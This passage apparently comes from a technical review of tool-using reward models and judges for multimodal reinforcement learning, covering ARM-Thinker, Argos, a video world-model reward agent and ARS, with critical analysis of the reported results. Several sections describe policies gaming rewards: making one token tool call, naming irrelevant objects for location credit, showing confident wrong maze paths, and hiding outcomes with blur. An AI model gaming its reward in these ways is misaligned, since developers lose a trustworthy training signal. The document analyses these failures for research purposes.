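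The advantage of checking in both directions may come partly from averaging two scores. In another experiment, Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that accuracy rises when the verifier checks a solution several times and averages the results. Two forward checks would take about as much computation as one in each direction, but they did not compare these options.

When a solution must pass both checks, a developer could run the backward agent only on solutions that the forward agent accepts. If the forward agent rejected half of all solutions, average token use would fall from 8,349 to about 6,230.

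## Checking images and documents: ARM-Thinker and Argos

The answer to a question may depend on a detail that fills less than a hundredth of a photograph, or on a single page of a long report. ARM-Thinker is a trained judge that can enlarge part of an image or look up a page before it decides. Argos, from Microsoft Research, uses object detectors and other models to check whether the things a policy refers to in its reasoning are in the picture, and its scores train the policy directly.

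### How a crop can change the verdict

Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, built their judge on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At each turn, the judge writes some reasoning and then either calls one tool or gives its verdict. It has three kinds of tool:

- a crop tool, which cuts out and enlarges part of an image
- two page tools, one that finds the pages of a document that best match a query and one that opens a page by its number
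- 19 text checks, which test whether an answer obeys a rule such as a word limit and return "true" or "false"

One test question is about which animals form four yellow patterns on a dark red box in an image of a shop aisle. One answer says fish, which is correct, and the other says crabs. Both answers rely on what is common on seafood packaging, so their wording gives the judge little help in choosing between them.

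Suppose the photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, but the judge first sees it reduced to 1,000 by 750. The box is then only 60 by 45 pixels, the patterns look like yellow smudges, and the judge might lean towards crabs. It calls the crop tool with the corners (620, 410) and (680, 470). The tool's coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, so these corners mark a 240-by-180-pixel region of the full-size photograph. The tool can double the size of a small crop, here to 480 by 360. The judge can now make out tails and fins, and changes its verdict to fish.

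The crop helps here because it comes from the full-size file, which contains detail that the reduced version lost. Enlarging the reduced version would not have restored that detail. The judge also has to find the box before cropping it.

Page retrieval can bring in evidence that the judge has not seen. The conference version, *ARM-Thinker* (2026), published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, describes how the search works. An encoder turns the query and every page into lists of numbers, and the tool returns up to five pages whose lists are closest to the query's, side by side in one image. In one example, two answers give different zip codes for the office that receives a consumer complaint form. The original Qwen model settled on a Las Vegas address and chose the wrong answer. ARM-Thinker searched the document, found a mailing address in Carson City on page 5 and chose the right answer.

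### Rewarding tool calls, then accuracy

ARM-Thinker was first trained to imitate stronger vision-language models, which used the tools to judge pairs of answers. Ding and colleagues kept only the judgements that had the right verdict, the right format and successful tool calls. This left about 40,000 general preference examples and 6,000 examples involving tools. Those 6,000 examples appear to be demonstrations of tool use, although the paper states that the judge learned to use tools through rewards alone, without demonstrations.

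Two stages of GRPO followed, using about 24,000 examples of image and document questions. The first stage rewarded the correct format and any attempt to call a tool, whether or not the verdict was right. The second stage added accuracy:

| Judgement | Reward in the second stage |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, tool called | format + attempt |
| Right verdict, no successful tool call | format + accuracy |
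| Right verdict, at least one successful tool call | format + accuracy + success |

Ding and colleagues intended the success bonus to reward tool calls that contribute to the verdict, but the formula only requires that a call worked. A judge that cropped an irrelevant corner of an image and then gave the right verdict would also earn the bonus.

Ding and colleagues compared this staged reward with two simpler ones. Rewarding only accuracy and format led to about 0.7 tool calls per judgement and a final accuracy of 77.5%. Adding a constant bonus for calling a tool raised these to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. The staged reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. The researchers attribute this to more disciplined tool use, but 1.12 and 1.15 are too close for the number of calls to explain much.

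The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem. Its models learned to make just one tool call, whatever the task, which was enough to satisfy the rewards for accuracy and reasoning. The developers then added a reward that compared the number of calls with an expert estimate of how many the task needed.

### What ARMBench-VL tests

Ding and colleagues also created ARMBench-VL, a benchmark for judges that use tools, which has 1,499 items in three parts. The 550 image items are about small details in high-resolution pictures, and the 460 document items usually depend on one page of a long document. In the remaining 489 items, the judge decides whether an answer about an image obeys a stated constraint, such as a length of 120 to 150 words.

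For the image and document items, a large language model wrote wrong answers similar in style and length to the right ones. The prompt specified a confident tone for both, so that a judge could not pick an answer just because it sounded more confident. Most items have two choices, but 92 image items have four, so guessing would score just under 50%.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | ARMBench-VL |
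|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original model | 50.1 | 47.1 | 46.1 |
| UnifiedReward-7B, a reward model without tools | 66.1 | 45.1 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0 | 58.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 65.5 | 63.3 |
| ARM-Thinker | 67.8 | 59.6 | 64.6 |

ARM-Thinker scores an average of 16.2 points higher than the original model. It leads UnifiedReward by only 1.7 points on VL-RewardBench, which covers general judgements about images, and scores lower on the part that tests for invented details (72.0% against 78.4%). Its lead is 14.5 points on RewardBench 2, but that benchmark contains only text, and UnifiedReward was designed for images.

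ARM-Thinker improved most on the constraint items of ARMBench-VL, from 45.4% to 73.8%, although the GRPO stages included no such examples. It rose from 51.8% to 67.6% on image details and from 41.1% to 52.4% on documents, but the document score is hard to distinguish from guessing. These results give little evidence that page retrieval makes the judge reliable on long documents, though it may work well in single examples.

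### ARM-Thinker with its tools switched off

Ding and colleagues also ran both models with and without tools. Of the benchmarks in this comparison, only ARMBench-VL tests the models as judges. In V\*Bench and HRBench, the models themselves answer questions about small details in images.

| Model | ARMBench-VL | V\*Bench | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | 46.1 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
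| Original model, with tools | 44.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| ARM-Thinker, no tools | 59.2 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 70.5 |
| ARM-Thinker, with tools | 64.6 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 73.7 |

Giving the original model tools lowered its scores, by as much as 25 points on V\*Bench. Xu and colleagues saw the same kind of drop when they gave an untrained judge a code interpreter.

Most of ARM-Thinker's improvement remained when its tools were off. On ARMBench-VL, it scored 13.1 points higher than the original model without tools, and turning them on added 5.4 points, for a total gain of 18.5. On the other three tests, the tools accounted for between 32% and 38% of the gain. The paper describes ARM-Thinker without tools as comparable to the original model, but the table shows it 6 to 13 points ahead.

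This comparison does not establish how much the tools helped, because Ding and colleagues, unlike Xu and colleagues with TIR-Judge, did not train a second judge without tools.

The paper counts tool calls but does not report how long they take or how much they cost. Its experiments test ARM-Thinker only as a judge and a problem-solver, so they do not show whether its scores would work well for training another model.

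### How Argos computes a reward

Argos does train a policy. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents*, started from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B and taught it to include locations in its reasoning. When the model mentions a dog, for example, it also gives the coordinates of a point on the dog. For videos, it also gives frame numbers or times.

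For each rollout, a multimodal model reads the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and chooses which scoring functions to run. Its instructions tell it to choose

1. one check of the locations, either for natural images and video or for charts, documents and other artificial images
2. one check of the answer, which can be an exact match, a numerical match within 5% or a language model's decision that two answers mean the same
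3. optionally, a check of the reasoning

These options allow only 12 combinations. The multimodal model also makes all its choices in advance, so it cannot request another check when a result looks odd. Argos is therefore more like RewardAgent's router than like ARM-Thinker.

To check a point in a photograph, a detector draws a box around the named object, and a second model traces the object's outline inside the box. The point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise, and the location score is the average over all points. For video, a larger vision-language model also checks whether each described event appears in the frames that the policy cites.

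The reasoning score is the probability a larger model assigns to the policy's answer after reading the policy's reasoning. It measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, so it can be high even when the reasoning is false.

Argos then combines the scores. In the main experiments, a wrong answer gets 0 whatever its other scores, and a right answer gets

reward = (1 + location score + 0.1 × reasoning score) / 2.1

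Suppose two of four rollouts give the right answer, each with a reasoning score of 0.8. The first places three of its four points correctly and the second places none. Their rewards are

- (1 + 0.75 + 0.08) / 2.1 = 0.87
- (1 + 0 + 0.08) / 2.1 = 0.51

The two wrong answers get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.42, +0.46, −0.94 and −0.94. A reward based only on the answer would give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training would not favor accurately placed points.

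Argos makes the other scores depend on a right answer. This limits the damage from mistakes by the detector or the larger models, because those mistakes cannot cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. It also means that Argos needs a known answer to every question. A policy could still gain location points by mentioning large, easily detected objects unrelated to the question, because the check does not test for relevance.

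### What training with Argos achieved

Tan and colleagues also used Argos to select training data. They had another model write reasoning that included locations, and Argos rejected examples with wrong answers or low scores. Only about 3% of the generated rollouts were usable. They trained the policy to imitate about 85,000 selected examples, then trained it with GRPO for about 80 steps on about 4,500 images and videos.

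The table compares it with Video-R1 and ViGoRL, two other models trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Original model | Video-R1 | ViGoRL | Argos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 54.4 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| CV-Bench 3D (depth and distance) | 77.9 | 57.2 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| CounterCurate (left/right and up/down) | 61.4 | 63.6 | 67.9 | 85.3 |
| HallusionBench (invented details) | 45.8 | 41.4 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
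| EB-Alfred (simulated household tasks) | 1.9 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| LIBERO (simulated robot arm) | 80.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

These gains reflect both the imitation training and the reward. To isolate the reward's effect, Tan and colleagues ran smaller experiments on about 1,500 examples, all starting from the same imitation-trained model. Across eight tests, the policy averaged 53.3 with the full Argos reward and 52.3 with a reward for the answer alone. On CounterCurate, it scored 81.9 with the full reward and 82.5 with the answer-only reward. Nearly all of the 24-point gain on that test in the main experiment therefore seems to come from something other than the location and reasoning scores.

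### The evidence on reward hacking

Tan and colleagues state that Argos helps reduce reward hacking, based on one small comparison. They trained two copies of the imitation-trained policy on part of a dataset of counting questions, one with Argos and one with a reward for the correct answer only. They tested both on 1,500 examples from a different dataset.

Microsoft's *Argos* blog post of January 2026 compares two copies of a model over 15 training steps, one trained with Argos and the other rewarded only for its answers. Both started at about 54% accuracy. The answer-only copy fell to about 50%, while the Argos copy rose slightly and then stayed level. Location accuracy differed much more, rising from about 39% to just over 50% with Argos and falling to about 10% with the answer-only reward.

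The experiment shows that a policy quickly stops giving accurate locations when they don't affect the reward. The fall in answer accuracy is more worrying, but it is small and comes from a single pair of short runs. Tan and colleagues don't report how the training reward changed in either run, which is needed to identify reward hacking. The paper's heading for this experiment refers to forgetting on unfamiliar data, which fits the results better than reward hacking does.

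The comparison reward was also a simple check against known answers, so the experiment does not show whether Argos is harder to exploit than a static reward model. It also does not test whether a policy would learn to fool the detector or the larger models that Argos depends on. Fifteen steps would be a short time to find out, since the drop in *Cooper* came only around step 120.

### Gains from tools and gains from training

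Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, examined whether visual agents solve more problems because of their tools. They tested two agents that answer questions themselves, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, but no reward models. Both agents write code that crops images or performs calculations. DeepEyesV2's training, like ARM-Thinker's, started with demonstrations, but according to *DeepEyesV2* (2025), its reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct answer and the right format.

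Guo and colleagues ran each agent with its tools and again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a text-only model from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on data from DeepEyesV2's training set, after rewriting the demonstrations to remove the tool calls. The ARM-Thinker experiments lack this kind of comparison. However, the text-only model trained on fewer examples than DeepEyesV2 and learned from a different model's rewritten reasoning.

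| Model | V\*Bench | HRBench 4K | ChartQA | MathVerse | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 86.2 | 45.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepEyesV2, with tools | 82.2 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepEyesV2, tools forbidden | 80.6 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 48.6 | 43.1 |
| Text-only model | 83.2 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 51.6 | 46.3 |

Tools helped DeepEyesV2 on charts, but the text-only model did slightly better on both tests of fine image detail and much better on WeMath, a mathematics test. Scores varied by up to 1.3 points between repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

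Either the text-only model or DeepEyesV2 without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Both figures are higher than they would be for a single model, because a problem counts if either tool-free model solved it. Based on the paper's results for each benchmark, DeepEyesV2 without tools solved about 85% of the problems it solved with tools, and Thyme without tools solved about 91%. Thyme's figure is also weak evidence about the value of tools, because Thyme called them on only about 800 questions, compared with about 28,000 for DeepEyesV2.

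When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, the calls corrected a wrong answer in 9.3% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 9.4%, compared with the same agent without tools. Guo and colleagues also left DeepEyesV2's code in place but blanked out the result. Its V\*Bench score was then 83.8, slightly higher than with the real results, but its MathVerse score fell from 52.2 to 48.0.

These findings apply most directly to ARM-Thinker's crop tool, because a crop comes from an image that the model has already seen. Better training may let the model read the detail without cropping. ARM-Thinker's V\*Bench score rose by 6.8 points without tools and by another 4.2 with them. The gain from tools is larger than DeepEyesV2's 1.6 points, perhaps because the two teams used different methods to train their models to use tools.

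The findings apply less well to page retrieval and word counts. A judge cannot find a zip code on a page it has never seen, however well it reasons. Guo and colleagues also did not test document search. Judging differs from answering, too, because the judge already has the candidate answers and only needs evidence for choosing between them.

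## Rewarding a video world model for supported task progress

A world model predicts what will happen in an environment, and one for robots can do this by generating video. Given a photograph of a green cube on a table and an instruction to put the cube in a tray, the model generates the frames that should follow. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such videos as material for planning and for training robots. A video is useful for these purposes only if the robot follows the instruction and the objects obey physics.

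In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (first posted in June 2026, revised in October), Li, Lin and colleagues used a tool-calling judge to train three world models. Each world model is the policy, and each rollout is one generated video. No real robot moves, so the judge cannot check the video against a physical outcome, and its tools can only help it examine the video more closely.

### Why training stays close to familiar video

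A video generator's starting noise normally determines the whole video. To give GRPO different rollouts to compare, the training software adds fresh noise at each denoising step. Too much noise makes the video jittery, and the reward model then scores footage it wasn't built for.

In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) therefore keep exploration near the kind of video the pretrained generator already produces. They add less noise and limit how far the policy can move between updates, partly to keep the reward reliable.

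Li and colleagues object that this caution limits what the policy can discover. If all the rollouts show nearly the same arm movement, GRPO has few differences to learn from. Wider exploration also gives the policy more chances to exploit a weak reward, but they argue that better verification should fix this.

Their evidence for this is thin. They trained world models with two rewards that use no tools, the static reward model VideoAlign and the single-pass judge UnifiedReward-Flex. The rewards stayed within a narrow range and the videos barely improved. Some videos scored well even though blur hid their defects, the arm hardly moved, the background had lost detail, or objects broke the laws of physics.

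The reward didn't rise here, as it normally does in reward hacking, though Li and colleagues use that term. Some of the scores were also not very high. VideoAlign gave one obscured clip 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality but only 0.35 for matching the instruction. UnifiedReward-Flex gave the clip with little movement 2.76 out of 5 for matching the instruction. The paper reports no benchmark results for these training runs.

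*Wan-R1* (2026) supports the argument more directly. It trained a video generator to solve mazes, and a general vision-language model judged whether each video showed a correct solution. The generator learned to show confident movement along plausible but wrong paths. Training was stable when a fixed rule instead gave partial credit for following the right path. Such a rule is possible for mazes because a program can check the path, but no simple rule can determine whether a gripper has really picked up a cushion.

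### Adding noise where things move

The exploration method that Li and colleagues propose, DynDiff-GRPO, concentrates the added noise on moving parts of the scene. At each step, the generator has an estimate of the finished video. The software compares neighbouring frames of this estimate and subtracts the average change across the frame, which leaves local movement such as that of an arm. It then multiplies the noise in each region by

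M = b + (1 − b) × (0.5D + 0.5B)

D is the strength of local movement, from 0 to 1. B is 1 where movement exceeds a cutoff and 0 elsewhere, and b is the minimum share of noise that every region receives.

The training settings list a base noise level b of 0.6. At that level, a patch of tabletop with D = 0.1 and B = 0 gets 62% of the full noise, while a moving gripper with D = 0.9 and B = 1 gets 98%. The arm's path can therefore vary between rollouts while the table changes less.

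Throughout training, DynDiff-GRPO produced more varied rollouts for the same prompt than CPS, the existing sampling method it builds on. Li and colleagues measured this variety using features from a general image model, so the result does not show that the videos are physically possible.

The method still limits how fast the policy can change, using a penalty that keeps it near the version that produced recent rollouts. It updates this reference version every two steps. Zheng and colleagues warn that when the limit applies only from one step to the next, small changes can add up and eventually lead to reward hacking. Such frequent updates come close to that case, so avoiding reward hacking depends heavily on the reward itself.

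### How the reward agent examines a clip

The reward agent is a prompted judge. In the training experiments, it runs on Doubao 2.1 Pro, a general multimodal model from ByteDance that was not trained for the job. The agent first does a quick check for unusable footage, then works through six stages.

1. **Observation.** The model describes what it sees in 32 evenly spaced frames, without knowing the instruction.
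2. **Requirements.** It lists the actions, objects, order and outcomes that the instruction requires. This list then stays fixed.
3. **Assessment.** It rates task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality, and cites the frames that support each judgement.
4. **Closer inspection.** It enlarges one or two regions and reviews every frame of clips with up to 81 frames. For longer clips, it adds up to 16 frames near those it has already seen. A tool called CoTracker3 follows points through the video and draws their paths on the images.
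5. **Reflection.** Another tool, WMReward, uses a video-prediction model to measure how surprising the clip is. The judge then looks at the footage again with this result in mind.
6. **Audit.** The judge checks whether its assessment missed a requirement, invented one or contradicts itself. It can make up to three rounds of repairs, each based on images.

The agent hides the instruction at first because a judge told that a robot should lift a cube may report a lift that never happened. Ma and colleagues found such errors in existing judges, including one that reported a bottle as correctly placed when it had landed beside its target.

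Both outside tools affect the score only through the judge, which has to interpret their results and can get them wrong. Point tracks may show that a cube and a gripper moved together, but they can't prove that the gripper was holding the cube. A clip may be surprising but physically possible.

The order of the stages is mostly fixed, and the model mainly chooses where to zoom in, so it has less freedom than ARM-Thinker.

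### From ratings to a reward

Fixed rules turn the judge's three ratings into numbers:

| Rating | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Task completion (T) | complete 1, mostly complete 0.8, partial 0.45, failed 0 |
| Physical plausibility (P) | plausible 1, minor defects 0.75, major defects 0.25 |
| Visual quality (V) | clear 1, mildly degraded 0.8, severely degraded 0.3 |

The score before any gate is

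(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

Physical plausibility appears twice, so major defects also reduce the credit for completing the task. If the robot handles the wrong object, T cannot exceed 0.2.

The reward gates then determine whether the score counts. The reward is zero if the evidence shows that the task failed, or if something essential to judging it is hidden in the video. If a required tool breaks down or the evaluation fails its consistency checks, the clip gets no reward value, not even zero, and the training software must retry it or leave it out. This keeps technical faults from counting against the video.

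In one of the paper's examples, the robot must pick up a green cube with its right arm and place it while keeping its left arm still. The left arm stays still, but the agent sees no grasp or placement. The paper gives a score of 0.280 before the gates, which fits a failed task (T = 0), plausible motion (P = 1) and mildly degraded images (V = 0.8):

(0 + 0.20 + 0.08) × 1 = 0.28

The failure gate reduces this to zero. In another example, a robot makes progress in opening a refrigerator drawer, but it moves the arm that should stay still and doesn't let go of the handle. With partial completion (T = 0.45), the same values of P and V give a score of 0.595, which the clip keeps because its progress is visible.

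The failure gate matters most when every rollout in a group fails. Suppose the arm stays still in two of four videos, and each scores 0.28 before the gates. In the other two, the robot reaches for the cube but its gripper passes through it, so P falls to 0.25 and the score to 0.08. The gate sets all four rewards to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Otherwise, GRPO would give the motionless videos an advantage of +1 and the attempts −1, which would teach the policy to do nothing.

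The gate for hidden content removes the incentive to blur or cover the decisive moment, but it also gives a reward of zero to a real success that the robot's own arm blocks from view. GRPO treats this zero the same as a clear failure, so training may favour movements that are easy to see over equally good ones that are harder to see.

### Tests on failed and obscured clips

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 180 videos, of which 100 were ordinary clips and 80 were designed to test for reward errors. According to automatic labels, 57 of the 80 showed failures, 20 showed partial or complete progress, and three were clips in which the outcome could not be seen. The agent and the direct scorer in this table both run on Doubao, which also judged whether each reward and its explanation were reasonable.

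| Reward | Positive rewards on 60 failed or unobservable clips | Zero rewards on 20 clips with progress | Reasonable rewards out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 60 | 0 | 35 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 60 | 0 | 42 |
| Direct scoring, no tools | 50 | 1 | 132 |
| Agent without failure gate | 48 | 3 | 174 |
| Full agent | 0 | 0 | 178 |

The agent also worked with a different underlying model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It gave positive rewards to three of the 60 clips and a zero to one of the 20, and Doubao rated 159 of the agent's 180 rewards as reasonable. When the same Qwen model scored the clips directly, it gave positive rewards to 57 of the 60.

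The first column exaggerates the difference between the rewards, because any score above zero counts as an error, however low. Without a gate, even the agent's formula would give at least 0.05 to any clip it can assess. GRPO mainly needs failures to score lower than successes, and the paper does not report how often each reward achieves this. It also does not test direct scoring with a failure gate, which might have removed many of the same errors.

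When the agent's stages were added one at a time, breaking the judgement into steps helped more than the tools did. A structured report, a list of requirements and an observation made without the instruction raised the number of reasonable judgements from 132 to 170, before the agent had enlarged any region or used an outside tool. Closer inspection, motion tracking and WMReward together raised it only to 172. RewardAgent's factuality check showed much the same pattern.

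Before the failure gate was added, false positives rose from 35 to 37 with motion tracking and to 40 with WMReward. These two outside tools were more useful in the full agent, where removing motion tracking caused six false positives and reduced reasonable judgements from 178 to 170. Removing WMReward caused five false positives and reduced reasonable judgements to 171.

These results come from the same 180 videos that Li and colleagues used to revise the agent through 16 versions. The model that powered the agent also judged its rewards, and it could read the agent's explanations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the videos and the model could make the results look better than they would be elsewhere.

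The difficult clips also differ from the exploits a policy might find during training. In the published examples, the researchers made the clips difficult by editing videos. One repeats its first frame throughout, while another shrinks later frames to 6 by 4 pixels and enlarges them again, which hides the outcome. The agent handled such clips well, but no policy had searched for the agent's weaknesses.

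### How well similar judges agree with people

Li and colleagues did not compare their agent's scores with human ratings. Ma and colleagues made this comparison for other judges, using 800 generated videos of robots and human hands that people had rated for physics and for following the instruction. Without tools, the scores from Seed-2.1-Lite, which is in the same model family as Doubao 2.1 Pro, had a correlation of 0.619 with the human ratings. The reward agent may do better because it examines each clip in stages, but nobody has tested it on these videos.

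Training a judge on robot footage clearly improved its score. RoboJudge-9B, which was trained on about 12,000 videos with human-checked scores, reached 0.719 without tools, while the best judge specialized in general video reached 0.489. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex were also built for general video, so a judge trained on robot footage would be a stronger baseline for the reward agent. *ReWorld* (2026) presents another reward model designed for robot video, which Li and colleagues did not test either.

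Showing a judge more frames may not help much. GPT-5.5's correlation with human ratings was 0.620 at both two and eight frames per second. If the reward agent's closer inspection helps, it may be because the agent checks particular doubts rather than because it sees more of the video.

### Training three world models

The training experiments used the robotics part of *PAI-Bench* (2025), which has 174 tasks. A vision-language model answers 913 questions about whether the generated videos are physically plausible and show what they should, and the Domain score is the percentage it answers correctly. The Quality score is the average of eight visual measures.

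| World model | Domain before | Domain after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, 2 billion parameters | 83.61 | 84.41 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Kairos3.0-Robot, 4 billion | 83.87 | 86.95 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Kairos3.1, 4 billion | 85.43 | 88.31 | 77.1 | 77.7 |

The Domain gains amount to about 7, 28 and 26 more correct answers. Li and colleagues, who are on the team behind the Kairos models, report one result for each trained model. Rescoring the same videos gave the same result, but that doesn't show how much the scores would vary with new videos or another training run.

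The evaluator, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was a different model from the Doubao judge that provided the rewards, which makes the test somewhat independent. However, the evaluator received only eight frames of each video, and no people checked its answers.

Visual quality is a less certain sign of progress. Most of Cosmos's gain came from closer resemblance to the starting image, which could also result from less movement. The eight measures include the smoothness of motion but not its amount. The paper also includes no test of whether a robot performs better when it plans or learns with the trained models.

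### Separating exploration from the reward

One set of experiments kept the reward agent the same and changed only how Kairos3.0-Robot explored. The table's first and last rows add the untrained model and the final result.

| Version of Kairos3.0-Robot | Domain |
|---|---|
| Before training | 83.87 |
| Reward agent with CPS rollouts | 84.03 |
| Reward agent with the extra noise in the wrong places | 83.25 |
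| Reward agent with DynDiff-GRPO rollouts | 85.63 |
| Reward agent with DynDiff-GRPO at higher resolution | 86.95 |

With ordinary CPS rollouts, training on the new reward improved the score by 0.16 points, or one or two questions. Switching to DynDiff-GRPO added another 1.60 points, about 15 questions. For comparison, turning off a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the video lowered the score by 0.56 points. The gain from the reward alone is therefore too small to mean much.

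The last 1.32 points came from training at a higher resolution and then generating the test videos at a still higher one. Li and colleagues state that the trained and original models had the same evaluation settings, but it is unclear whether the original model also generated videos at the highest resolution. If it did not, part of the reported 3.08-point gain may not come from reinforcement learning.

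The third row shows a control in which Li and colleagues shifted the noise pattern by half the frame's width and height, so the extra noise no longer lined up with the moving parts. The policy then scored lower than before training, even though the reward agent was unchanged, which shows that a better reward agent does not make every kind of exploration useful.

The paper does not report a run in which a static reward model scores the same DynDiff-GRPO rollouts, and its central argument needs that comparison. Its training with VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex used an older method, DanceGRPO. Broader exploration might have helped just as much with either of those rewards, or it might have led the policy to exploit them.

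With the reward agent fixed, better exploration made most of the measurable difference, so the experiments don't show that weak verification is what limits training. The results fit the paper's more modest claim that exploration and verification should improve together, but the paper lists matched training comparisons as future work.

### Late exploitation and cost

The paper does not show whether the policy eventually learned to fool the reward agent. It reports benchmark scores for trained models but does not compare the reward with an independent score as training continued, and it omits the number of training steps. Both omissions matter because reward hacking can develop slowly, as it did when Su and colleagues trained a video generator on a frozen reward and real footage.

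*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, proposes a test for this problem. A panel of independent judges would score the policy at every saved stage of training. If the training reward kept rising but the panel's scores did not, the policy would probably be exploiting its reward. The survey also observes that claims that a reward model resists hacking come from its developers, as they do here.

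Li and colleagues also did not measure what the reward agent costs to run. Each round of training produced 16 videos for each of 16 prompts, or 256 in total. The agent can reuse the list of requirements for videos with the same prompt, but the other five stages must run for each video. At one model call per stage, a round would need about 1,300 calls, many of them with dozens of images. Repairs and retries would add more calls, and the service handles at most eight requests at a time. VideoAlign could score the same videos without calling an outside model.

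## Estimating a robot's progress from video: ARS

A recording of a robot attempting a task can contain both useful and unhelpful actions. The robot might lift a pot correctly and then drop it, or succeed only after three clumsy grasps. A single score for the whole recording doesn't show which actions helped. A progress reward estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame, from 0 to 1. Developers can then train a policy only on the actions during which progress rose.

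The Agentic Reward System (*ARS*; Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a tool-using judge that estimates a robot's progress from video. It scores recordings of robots acting in a simulator or a laboratory, not generated videos such as those from a world model. It works by prompting Qwen3.6-27B, a general vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, and needs no reward-model training.

### Robometer, a static progress model

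The main static alternative is Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It takes eight frames as input and gives each one a progress value and a probability of success.

In successful demonstrations, frame t of T gets the progress label t/T, so the fourth of eight frames counts as half done whatever the robot is doing. This rule makes no sense for failures, so Robometer learned from them by ranking a successful recording above a failed one for the same instruction. Its training data also included reversed videos with decreasing labels, and videos paired with another task's instruction, with every frame labeled zero.

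In reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, rewards from Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward, an older static model. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

### From a video to a checked list of events

ARS splits the work between two agents, which can run on the same model. One proposes a timeline of events, and the other verifies it and draws the progress curve. Either agent can look more closely at part of the video by choosing a stretch of frames, how densely to sample it and, if useful, a region of the image to enlarge.

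In one 520-frame recording, a simulated robot has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The proposing agent watched the whole video, inspected it more closely nine times and listed eight events, including turning the knob (frames 95 to 127), accidentally switching the burner off again (128 to 180) and placing the pot (340 to 370).

The verifying agent received this list but not the reasoning behind it, and made eight inspections of its own. It judged that the robot had grasped the knob well before frame 95 and moved the start of that event to frame 46. A person who examined the video put the start at frame 56, so the estimate went from 39 frames late to 10 frames early.

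The verifying agent then sets progress values at chosen frames and fills in the values between them. In this recording, progress rises as the robot turns the knob, falls when the burner goes off and rises again as the pot reaches the stove. Failed attempts do not raise the progress value.

Software around the agents enforces several rules:

- The footage that an agent cites for an event must cover the event's whole interval.
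- The events together must cover the whole recording.
- The verifying agent can confirm an event only with footage it requested itself, including frames from before and after the event where they exist.
- Any change to an event cancels its confirmation.

In the stove recording, these rules blocked the verifying agent's first attempt to extend the knob event, because the clip it cited, frames 90 to 140, did not include the new start. The agent added a clip of frames 0 to 100, which it had already inspected, and the second attempt succeeded. The software can check which frames an agent requested but not whether the agent understood them, and the corrected boundary was still ten frames off.

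### The right video with the wrong instruction

A progress model can do well on successful demonstrations just by giving later frames higher values. To test whether the values depend on the instruction, Hu and colleagues made 500 simulated recordings of a robot moving one of two objects on a table. They paired each recording with both the correct instruction and one that named the other object. The robot never approaches that object, so progress under the wrong instruction should stay flat.

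They used three main measures:

- **Value-order correlation** is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time under the correct instruction. It equals 1 if every later frame has a higher value.
- **False-progress suppression** is the share of a recording's duration, under the wrong instruction, in which predicted progress does not rise. If it rises for 12 seconds of a 30-second recording, the score is 0.6.
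- **The progress gap** is the average final progress under the correct instruction minus the average peak progress under the wrong one. ARS scored 0.904 and Robometer 0.366.

The table gives results for the first two measures. Its last column gives the share of time in which predicted progress rose under the correct instruction, which should be 100%. LRM is another trained static model. TOPReward prompts a vision-language model, here with 32 billion parameters, to judge whether the task is complete, and uses the probability of "True" as its progress estimate. It uses the model without further training.

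| Reward | Value-order correlation | False progress suppressed | True progress detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRM | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.159 |
| TOPReward | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.723 |
| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.978 |
| ARS | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.908 |
| ARS auditing Robometer | 0.988 | 0.915 | 0.899 |

Robometer ordered the frames almost perfectly, but its progress estimate also rose about three quarters of the time under the wrong instruction. Small fluctuations explain little of this, since ignoring increases of 0.01 or less raised its suppression only to 0.306. LRM's high suppression is misleading because its curves were mostly flat under both instructions. Among the systems without an audit, only ARS did well in all three columns.

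Robometer failed even though its training included mismatched instructions. Those examples paired videos from different tasks, so the scene may often have been enough to show the mismatch. Here both objects are on the table, and the two instructions differ only in the object they name.

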